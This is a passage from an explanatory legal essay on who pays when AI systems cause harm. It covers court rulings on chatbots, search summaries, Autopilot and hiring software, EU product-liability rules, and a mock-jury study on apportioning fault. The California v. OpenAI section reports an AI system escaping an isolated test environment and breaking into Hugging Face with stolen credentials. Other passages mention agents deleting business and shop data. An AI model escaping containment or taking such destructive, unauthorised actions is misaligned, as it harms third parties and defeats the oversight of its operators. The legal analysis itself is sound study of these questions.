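Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took the first argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat window. He also found that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or why they should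 have to check one against the other.

Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, the difference between the price of the tickets and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the award to $812.02.

Rivers decided the case under negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to prove a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss. The decision therefore does not require a company to pay whenever its chatbot is wrong, though people often cite it as if it did. The duty of care was never in much doubt because Moffatt was a paying customer. Carelessness was easy to establish because Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it was or how it had been tested. A company with good records of testing and correction might have contested that point more effectively.

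### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for a Munich publishing house. People who ran that search got an overview that began with "Yes". It described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and linked it to subscription traps. One of the sources it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher.

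The publisher and one of its subsidiaries complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints at that address and directed them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. The publisher and its subsidiary then went to court.

Under German law, a search engine that only lists other people's pages is liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. Google's main defence was that the same rule should apply to an overview because it also merely displays third-party information. Google added that users can see the links and know that they should check AI output.

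The regional court, LG München I (2026), rejected this on 28 May 2026. It held that the overview's claims were Google's own statements, because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms. The judges saw no reason to extend search engines' special protection to the overview, since people could hardly use the internet without search engines but can use it perfectly well without AI summaries. Users' ability to check the links did not help Google either, because the overview read as a complete answer and gave no sign that it might be unreliable.

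The court was also concerned that the publisher would have nobody to sue if Google were not liable, because the owners of the linked websites had not made the false claims.

The court treated the overview as Google's own statement when deciding liability, but gave it less protection as free expression because it came from an algorithm and did not reflect anybody's conviction. These positions are consistent if liability depends on who controls a statement and free-expression protection depends on whether someone means it. Still, a company in Google's position can be liable like an author while having less protection for free expression than an author would.

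The court issued an interim injunction against Google but did not order it to pay damages. The injunction forbids Google to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google must also pay 80% of the court costs. The court refused the injunction on two points, including an alleged link to a debt collection company. An injunction of this kind does not require fault, but damages under the same provision of the German Civil Code require intent or negligence. So the ruling doesn't settle whether a careful company would have to compensate a publisher for lost sales. Because the publisher had complained, the judges also left open whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains.

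Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) in June that it intended to appeal.

### From Google to a company that bought its chatbot

Google built the system it deployed, so the Munich court could easily say that Google controlled the algorithms. Most deployers can't change the model they use. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm decided a case closer to their situation.

The defendant was a cosmetic clinic whose two managing doctors present themselves as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". When asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the clinic's chatbot said they were, though neither held that qualification. In reply to further questions, it gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued under unfair competition law.

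The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human decision lay behind its answers. It also said that a contractor had built and trained the chatbot using only the clinic's own texts, which were accurate. The court held the clinic responsible anyway, because it had decided to put the chatbot on its website and could set limits on what it answered. After the complaint, the clinic had the chatbot reprogrammed with a new instruction and a filter for the word "specialist", and the false answers stopped. The judges took this as proof that the clinic could control the answers.

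A useful test of whether a deployer controls a system it bought is whether it can fix an error soon after a complaint. A company that can do so within days will struggle to argue that it had no influence over the error. The test is a little harsh, because a company may be able to block a known error without having been able to predict it. That difference hardly matters if the company is only ordered to stop the error, but it would matter more if a customer sought damages for negligence.

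The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims and pay €260 towards the association's costs. CMS reports in *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) that the ruling was not final as of June 2026 and that the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Vetrugno (2026) argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that courts applying different statutes are converging on holding companies responsible for what their AI systems tell the public, citing these two decisions and earlier ones from Frankfurt and Hamburg. The pattern is real but may be less uniform than that. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the Munich judgment with another German ruling on AI answers and finds that they take different approaches.

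### The careful deployer and the stranger

These rules leave at least one kind of claimant without compensation. Suppose a company's AI agent, which collects product prices from the web, sends so many requests to a small shop's website that the site crashes and the shop loses a day of sales. The company had tested the agent, limited its access and monitored it, and nothing had suggested that it would do this.

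The shop bears the loss. It has no contract with the company, and even if the company owed it a duty of care, the company took reasonable care. The shop is not the company's patient or employee, so there is no obvious non-delegable duty. The agent published nothing about the shop, so the shop can't rely on the rules on false statements either.

If a careless employee had crashed the site in the same way, the company might have been vicariously liable, provided the employee owed the shop a duty of care. So a company that replaces employees with AI agents can shift some of the cost of mistakes onto strangers, which conflicts with the delegation argument. A ban like California's on blaming the AI would not help the shop, because it creates no new liability. The shop could try suing the agent's developer, but England's strict liability for defective products does not currently cover pure software.

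Too few AI cases have reached the courts to know how often this will happen. Judges can narrow the gap without new legislation, because once crashes like this one become well known, they are foreseeable, and a company that doesn't guard against them is no longer careful. This helps the second shop more than the first.

The gap may be wider in practice than in theory, because a shop owner whose website has crashed can rarely tell whether the deployer skipped its testing. According to CMS, Ian Jeffery, the Law Society's chief executive, has called for making it easier to prove what caused an AI harm and who should pay.

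### The lender's answers

Suppose that English law applies to the invented lender, and that a wrong rejection gets past the reviewers and costs the applicant $2,000.

The rejected applicant probably has no contract with the lender, since the lender refused to make one. But if she already banked there and her account terms promised a loan to any customer who met certain criteria, which she did, the lender would have broken its promise, and its careful testing of the model would not be a defense.

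The lender probably did not owe the applicant a duty of care. English courts are reluctant to award compensation in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility for the claimant's finances, and a lender does not normally do so by considering an application. If a court did find a duty, it would then have to decide whether the lender was careless. The model's error rate (60 wrong out of 1,200 recommended rejections, or 5%) would not settle that by itself. The court would also consider how often competent lenders make the same mistake, what testing this lender did and whether its four reviewers could realistically catch errors.

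Vicarious liability adds little. A reviewer who approves the rejection without reading the file may have been careless, but the lender is liable for her carelessness only if she is herself liable to the applicant. She is no more likely than the lender to owe the applicant a duty of care. The lender also has no obvious non-delegable duty, because an applicant is not in its care the way a patient is in a hospital's.

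The applicant's strongest claim may rest on the rejection message. If the lender's system told her that she did not meet its lending criteria, the statement was false. If she believed it and took the more expensive loan as a result, her claim starts to resemble Moffatt's. She would still have to prove that the lender owed her a duty of care over what it told her, which is harder for someone the lender has turned away than for a customer who has bought a ticket. If the lender also told a credit reference agency that she had failed its checks, it would have made a false statement about her to a third party. A reviewer's approval would help to show that the lender participated in the publication.

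Other laws may give her a claim that these four questions don't cover, for example if the model discriminated against her or the lender broke data protection rules. If no such law applies and the lender took reasonable care, she is in much the same position as the shop owner. With 60 wrong recommendations a week at $2,000 each, applicants could be left with up to $120,000 in losses a week.

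## When the developer must pay

An applicant who can't recover her $2,000 from the lender may turn to the company that built the screening model. The developer chose the training data, has probably sold the same model to other lenders and may have more money than any of them. But the applicant never dealt with the developer, so she has no contract to enforce. If she sues in negligence, courts will be as reluctant to compensate her purely financial loss as they are when she sues the lender.

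Claimants therefore need other ways to hold the developer liable. The European Union is extending strict liability for defective products to software. In the United States, crash victims have sued under product liability law and a job applicant has sued under discrimination law. States have also begun to sue developers on the public's behalf.

### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Products on the market before then stay under the 1985 rules. The new definition of a product includes software.

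Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a model this way is therefore not liable for its defects, but a company that builds the model into a paid product is liable for them, as well as for defects in the rest of the product.

"Manufacturer" is a broad term in the directive. A recital, which DataGuidance's *EU* summarises, expressly includes developers of AI systems. The term also covers a company that puts its own name on somebody else's product, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand. A company that develops software for its own use counts too, so a hospital that builds its own diagnostic tool can be both deployer and manufacturer.

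The claimant can also sue the maker of a defective component, such as the foundation model inside an app. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable too. If neither is in the EU, the claimant can sue a company that stores, packs or dispatches the product, but this is little help when customers use the developer's model over the internet.

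### Errors and defects

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after release.

They also consider when the product left the manufacturer's control. A toaster does so when it leaves the factory, but a developer that can still update its software keeps control for much longer. That developer can't escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect, or that the product became dangerous only because the developer failed to supply a safety update.

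An AI system can make an error without being legally defective. Suppose a diagnostic tool misses 4 tumours in every 100. Each of those four patients has suffered from an error, but perhaps no patient has a right to expect a tool that never misses. A court would need to compare the tool with something, such as radiologists, rival tools or the accuracy the developer advertised. The directive leaves that choice open, although it prevents a court from calling a product defective merely because a better one exists. Strict liability may therefore be less strict than it sounds for systems that make a steady percentage of mistakes, because the parties can still argue about how good the system should have been.

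### How the directive helps claimants with proof

The burden of proof still lies with the claimant. With AI this could easily defeat a good claim, so the directive contains several aids.

Suppose an app that calculates insulin doses tells a patient to inject far too much, and he ends up in hospital. He has the app's message and his medical records, but he doesn't know how the model arrived at the dose.

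1. He shows the court enough to make his claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can require it in a form that he can understand. If the evidence includes trade secrets, the court can take steps to keep them confidential.
2. If the developer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective. It presumes the same if he shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
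3. Once he has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused his injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.
4. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, he needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The developer can rebut every one of these presumptions. It might show, for example, that the patient had typed in the wrong weight.

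A tenfold overdose would probably count as an obvious malfunction. The fourth step would matter more to a patient whose recommended doses had been slightly too high for months, because no single message would look wrong. He would probably still need an expert, and he would have to make his claim plausible before he could see any of the developer's records. But he would have a much better chance of finding out how the app chose his dose than the offender in *State v Loomis*, who never learned how COMPAS had calculated his risk score.

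### The losses it leaves out

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. Only individuals can claim for their own losses. An injured person can recover lost earnings because they result from the injury, but the directive does not cover financial loss by itself.

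So the lender's rejected applicants would get nothing from the directive, even if they lived in the EU and could prove the model was defective, because their losses involve no injury, damaged property or lost data. PocketOS could not have claimed under it either, since it is a company and the coding agent deleted business records.

ActuIA gives another example of a financial loss that the directive would not cover. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that if they gave an AI agent their login details, they would bear the resulting losses. Many AI systems make decisions about money, jobs and credit, so the exclusion leaves much of the harm they can do outside the directive.

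### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, including some claims for losses outside the product rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

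The European Parliament debated reviving such rules on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it junk and hold the manufacturer liable. She wanted a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI safety. The centre-right argued more broadly that Europe needs less regulation.

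The Commission has taken Kokalari's side. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has repeatedly said the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. That position is reasonable on prevention if regulators enforce the Act, though Axel Voss, another member of the Parliament, has complained that they are not enforcing it well enough. It is weaker on compensation, because a regulator can fine a developer under the Act, but the fine does not go to the person harmed. The Act could help that person indirectly, since a court can presume a defect when a developer has broken a mandatory safety rule, but only if the product rules cover the harm.

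Agius Saliba and van Sparrentak were also asking for somewhat different things. The withdrawn directive concerned proof of fault, whereas the manufacturer of an exploding charger is liable without fault. The new product rules already provide much of that liability without fault when AI injures someone. They cover testing much less, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that several members of the Parliament see a gap here, because neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies run experiments that go wrong.

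### Benavides v. Tesla

American product liability claims often go to a jury, which may have to compare a developer's fault with a user's. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

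Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla liable, assigning 33% of the fault to the company and 67% to McGee, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury decided the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped to make drivers inattentive. McGee had already settled with the claimants.

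Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Because Tesla's share of the fault was 33%, this implies a total loss of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. These made up most of what Tesla owed, and its share of the fault did not directly affect them. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

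In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set aside the verdict, finding that the evidence supported it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, and its allies urged the appeals court to overturn it. They argued that the verdict would create a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages were excessive. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending that summer.

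If the verdict survives, developers will find it harder to avoid all liability by blaming a careless user, at least when their own design or marketing encouraged the carelessness. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, though. Drivers also use Autopilot for one fairly predictable purpose, so a jury can work out what a distracted driver is likely to do much more easily than what a chatbot's users might do.

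### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it. He alleges that every application failed, and that one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

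The federal discrimination laws in the case against Workday apply to employers and employment agencies, and they define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin relied on the definition in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She reasoned that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer hands it a task that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. In her view, it makes no difference whether the company does the work with people or with software.

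Schneier and Sanders propose treating the AI system itself as the deployer's agent, whereas the agent here is Workday, a company that a claimant can sue and that has money of its own.

Lin supported her reading with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be.

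She also limited which vendors count as agents. If an employer sorted its staff by birthdate in a spreadsheet and filtered out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's vendor would not be the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by rejecting some applicants and recommending others.

At that stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so she made no finding that Workday had discriminated. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the claims of disparate impact proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, regardless of intent.

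In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she let further claims proceed, including one that the software treats gaps in employment history as a sign of disability. Workday told Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, that its technology looks only at job qualifications.

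On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and refuse a wider class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. Workday argues that it is a vendor that "made none of the decisions" the applicants challenge, and that each employer configures the tools and decides whom to reject. It also points out that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

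If those figures are right, many of these applicants can't blame the software for their rejections. The figures are weaker evidence that the software is unbiased, because most applications fail everywhere and a simple comparison of rejections and unanswered applications would not reveal a modest bias. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Discrimination law can compensate some financial losses that the EU's product rules exclude, but it would not help most of the lender's 60 applicants. They would have to show that the model's mistakes fell disproportionately on a protected group. To hold the developer liable, they would also need a lending law that covers a lender's agents, as these employment laws cover an employer's agents.

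### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that endangers the community.

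California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Bonta counted it as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

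The first part of this reply could help or hurt OpenAI. If every major lab has the same problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors. But a problem known to every major lab is hard to call unforeseeable. Which point matters more may depend on whether OpenAI had safer ways to run the test.

Bonta wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. Neither remedy would compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. The case also concerns a developer that was running its own system, so it won't settle who pays when a customer's use of a model goes wrong.

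Florida's lawsuit may come closer to that. In June 2026 the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harms it attributes to the public's use of ChatGPT. The claims include strict liability, negligence and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026).

### Defences when the model is general-purpose

Developers are unlikely to escape liability by blaming the model's autonomy. California has banned that defence, and Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* predicts that "the AI did it" is unlikely to persuade English judges. Other defences are more promising, but they are harder to apply to products with many uses than to those with a single purpose.

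Misuse is harder to define for a general-purpose model than for an office chair. If someone stands on the chair to change a light bulb, a court can ask whether the maker should have expected it, but a general-purpose model has no natural limit on its uses. A developer that advertises its model for writing, coding and everyday advice will struggle to call a health question misuse, even if its terms of use forbid relying on the answer. It has a better argument when someone deliberately uses the model to commit a crime, and Ferguson took roughly that view in his dissent in the Rytr case. Under the EU directive, a developer whose product is defective can't reduce what it owes because a third party also contributed to the harm, but it can if the injured person was at fault.

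A developer can also argue that another company's changes caused the harm. In the EU, a component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. So if an app company connects a properly working model to a hospital's drug orders without any check on the dose, the model's developer has a good defence. That defence is weaker if the model itself produces made-up doses.

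Customers often fine-tune general-purpose models by training them further on their own data. A company that substantially modifies a model without the developer's consent, and then markets it or puts it into use, becomes a manufacturer itself. But modifications the developer authorises count as within its control, so a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service may remain liable for defects its customers introduce.

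Under US discrimination law, a developer's liability for a general-purpose model may depend on whether the model is more like Lin's spreadsheet or Workday's tools. Suppose a manager pastes 200 CVs into a chatbot and asks which to reject. The chatbot makes the selection, which a spreadsheet doesn't do, and this favours the claimant. But it helps the developer that, unlike Workday, it never offered to screen applicants and may not know that its chatbot has done so. Lin's order doesn't settle the question because it concerned a specialised product. Legislators can settle such questions by statute, as Colorado has partly done by limiting developers' liability.

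Disclaimers give a manufacturer little protection against an injured person's claim in the EU, because it can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability under the directive. A warning can still help by changing how much safety people have a right to expect. A warning not to use an app to calculate insulin doses is useful to a patient. A notice that the model may make mistakes is much less informative, because it applies equally to every use. Disclaimers and liability caps are far more effective between companies.

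Finally, under the EU's state-of-the-art defence, a developer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product reached the market or while it was under the developer's control. The defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, even if the developer never looked for it. EU countries can keep or introduce rules that remove this defence, though new rules must be limited to particular kinds of product.

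The defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered, not known defects that nobody can fix. Developers know that general-purpose models sometimes confidently state falsehoods, so they can't call that tendency undiscoverable. They have a stronger case if a model fails in a way that no researcher had seen and no available test would have revealed.

Negligence law requires only reasonable care, so a known but incurable fault could produce the opposite result. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties. Claimants could still argue that releasing such a system was itself careless. That argument is easier to make against an agent built for one dangerous task than against a general-purpose model with millions of harmless uses.

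## Dividing a loss among several parties at fault

Suppose a court finds the lender and the developer both at fault for the same wrong rejection. The court then needs a rule for dividing the applicant's $2,000 loss between them. The choice of rule matters most when one company can't pay.

Courts generally divide a loss among parties at fault in two steps. A judge or jury first assigns each party a percentage of the fault. The court then uses local rules to convert those percentages into payments. These rules vary, so the same percentages can lead to very different payments in neighbouring US states.

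### From percentages to payments

Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla owed 33% of the compensation in the Autopilot case. If a defendant cannot pay, the claimant loses that defendant's share.

Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the whole award from any one party at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a $100,000 loss for which the claimant bears 1% of the fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer defendant 98%. The claimant can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. That defendant can usually try to recover the poorer defendant's share afterwards, but the poorer defendant may be unable to pay.

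Proportionate liability and joint and several liability differ in who bears the risk that a defendant can't pay. Under proportionate liability, the risk falls on the claimant, who did not choose the defendants and may have done nothing wrong. Joint and several liability shifts it to whichever defendant still has money, even if that defendant's fault was slight.

American states have adopted several compromises. Some make a defendant jointly and severally liable only if its share of the fault passes a threshold, often 50% or 51%. Others divide any uncollectible share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. In the 1983 California case *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault bore 20% and 80% of the liability.

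When liability depends on a fault threshold, it can matter a great deal whether one party's fault is added to another's. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. Neither share reached the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability, but the court added them together because the employer answers for its employee. The total of 64% made the employer jointly and severally liable. If an AI system had done the employee's work, the jury could not have assigned the system any fault, and the employer would have reached the threshold only if the jury had assigned most of that 19% to the employer directly.

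The claimant's own fault can also reduce the award. Under comparative negligence, a claimant who is 10% at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $90,000. Under the older American rule of contributory negligence, which Maryland still follows, a claimant who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. A common compromise bars recovery only for claimants who bear at least half the fault. In English law, "contributory negligence" reduces the award rather than barring it.

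### The leaked manuscript

One of the invented cases in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment shows how much these rules can change a payment. An author with a $100,000 book deal emailed his unpublished novel to a few friends as an ordinary PDF, although his publisher had advised him to consider view-only links. Instead of reading it, one friend, an editor, uploaded it to an AI system and asked for feedback. The company behind the system trained it on users' uploads unless they opted out. Other users later got long excerpts out of the system and posted them online, and the publisher cancelled the deal.

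The author sued the editor, who used the AI system, and the company that developed and deployed it, which the study calls the deployer. Three of the people judging the case first assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI system. They then learned that an AI system can't bear legal fault, so they had to reassign its 15%.

After the AI system was removed, one of them gave the system's entire share of the fault to the deployer. Another raised everyone's share roughly in proportion. A third raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, but cut the deployer's to 30%.

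The table shows the author's total award under comparative negligence and how much of it he could collect from the deployer if the editor had no money.

| Final fault: author / deployer / editor | Total award | Proportionate liability | Reallocation | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 | about $84,600 | $90,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 | about $79,700 | $88,000 |
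| 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 | about $54,500 | $75,000 |

Joint and several liability protects the author if the editor cannot pay, and so it also protects him when a juror shifts fault from the AI system to the editor. It does not protect him when a juror shifts fault to the author himself, which is why his award drops from $90,000 to $75,000 even when everyone can pay.

A threshold can turn a small disagreement between jurors into a large difference in what the author can collect. In a state where joint and several liability starts at 51%, he could collect $90,000 from a deployer with 55% of the fault but only $47,000 from one with 47%. In Maryland he would get nothing under any of the three findings, because he is partly at fault in each.

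### How mock jurors moved the AI system's fault

In the experiment, 199 people in the United States each judged two of four cases. One was the manuscript case. In the other three, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a man with a kidney condition fasted on a friend's advice after reading an AI diet plan, and an AI system deleted a shop's data while fixing a restaurant's website. Every claimant lost $100,000 and had done something that contributed to it.

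In the first of three phases, the participants divided the fault among the claimant, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the AI system couldn't bear any fault and divided it again among the three legal persons. In the third, they learned how the law would convert their percentages into money and answered again, using a calculator that showed the resulting payments.

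In the first phase, 69 of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both cases (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one. Across all individual judgments, participants gave it some fault in 97 of 389. They did so in nearly 40% of judgments about the manuscript and the deleted data, but in only about 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet. Participants who saw the AI systems they used as having humanlike minds gave the system only slightly more fault, if any.

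Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the claimant or the user is blamed for the AI system's fault. They measure it in two ways.

The absolute measure is based on the idea that the deployer should take over all of the AI system's fault, much as an employer answers for an employee. The claimant's and user's shares should then stay the same, and any appreciable rise in either counts as leakage. Leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%). Only the claimant's share rose in 23, only the user's in 31, and both in 17.

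The proportional measure adjusts for the three remaining shares having to add up to 100% again. In the manuscript case, removing the AI system leaves 85 points of fault, so the author's 10% becomes 10/85, or 11.8%, and the editor's 35% becomes 41.2%. Only a rise beyond these figures counts as leakage. By this measure, 26 of 95 judgments (27%) showed leakage, excluding two judgments that had given the AI system all the fault. The juror who scaled everyone up shows leakage on the absolute measure but not on the proportional one.

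The 73% figure is worrying mainly to someone who thinks the deployer should take over the AI system's fault. There is a good argument for that view, since the author didn't become more careless when the AI system dropped out of the case. But about 25 of the 97 judgments concern the kidnapping and diet cases, which the researchers wrote so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm. Participants may have refused to pass the AI system's fault to the deployer in those cases for that reason.

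The 27% figure doesn't depend on this view of deployers, so it is better evidence that people compare the remaining parties differently once they can no longer blame the AI system. Some of it may still come from people changing their minds when they answer the same question twice. A comparison group that never had the option of blaming the AI system would have helped separate these two effects. It would also have been closer to a real trial, where the system isn't on the verdict form.

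The participants also differed from a typical jury. They all had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed 100 to 1,000 earlier studies on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. They read a paragraph about each case instead of listening to witnesses, and they decided alone. Discussion might correct a juror who had shifted the machine's fault to the claimant, or it might persuade the other jurors to do the same. The experiment is better evidence that such shifts occur than of how common they would be in court.

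### Would jurors exploit joint and several liability?

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for parties that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause a single harm. If a company that is only 1% at fault can be made to pay for the entire harm, a juror who sympathizes with the victim might assign 1% of the fault to a rich company so that the victim is paid in full.

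The third phase tested this worry. Some participants learned a rule under which the payment changes sharply at a threshold, such as joint and several liability or a bar on recovery by claimants with half the fault. Others learned only rules without a threshold. Only 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%) in the first group changed enough to cross the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the second. A pooled analysis found a small shift of 3.9 percentage points in the claimant's favour.

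Participants who did cross the threshold either gave no reasons or gave reasons about the facts, and never mentioned the money. One raised the deployer's fault in the manuscript case from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the editor to believe his upload would be safe, which was not stated in the case. Another cut a claimant's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same explanation as before. A judge reading either explanation would have had trouble telling that the threshold had made a difference.

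These results reduce the worry but don't remove it. For joint and several liability itself, the estimated shift was 0.6 points, but the margin of error runs from −6.4 to 7.5. The participants also had no information about who could pay, whereas jurors in a real case between an AI company and one of its users could probably guess.

The proposal has precedents. Nevada and Oregon generally use proportionate liability but keep joint and several liability for some kinds of pollution, and the EU's new product rules make companies jointly and severally liable when they are liable for the same damage. The main drawback is that small developers and deployers might have to pay for other parties' fault as well as their own. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this but think the stronger incentive to prevent harm, and to insure against it, would be worth it. Their proposal wouldn't help claimants in the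 23 judgments where only the claimant's share had risen.

### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

Colorado's legislators chose not to extend joint and several liability. Section 6-1-1707 of the state's new AI law, enacted by *Senate Bill 26-189*, deals with claims under state discrimination law over decisions that an automated system materially influenced. It covers lending, jobs, housing, insurance, health care and several other fields, and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

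In these cases the court must divide fault among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The section creates no new joint and several liability but preserves any that existing law allows. It also gives courts no new power to assign part of the liability to the claimant. Unless existing law provides otherwise, any share that someone would like to assign to the AI system must therefore go to a company, which rules out one of the options in the mock-jury experiment.

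Suppose the invented lender operates in Colorado and its model discriminates against an applicant because of her race. A court awards her $2,000 and finds the lender 70% at fault and the developer 30% (these figures are also invented). The lender owes $1,400 and the developer $600. If the developer has gone out of business, she may never collect the $600 unless she can rely on an existing rule of joint and several liability.

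The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If the lender bought a model for credit card applications and used it for mortgages without the developer's involvement, the developer would owe nothing under this section. But the list is fairly broad, so a developer that advertises a tool for "any lending decision" will find it hard to argue later that mortgages were not an intended use.

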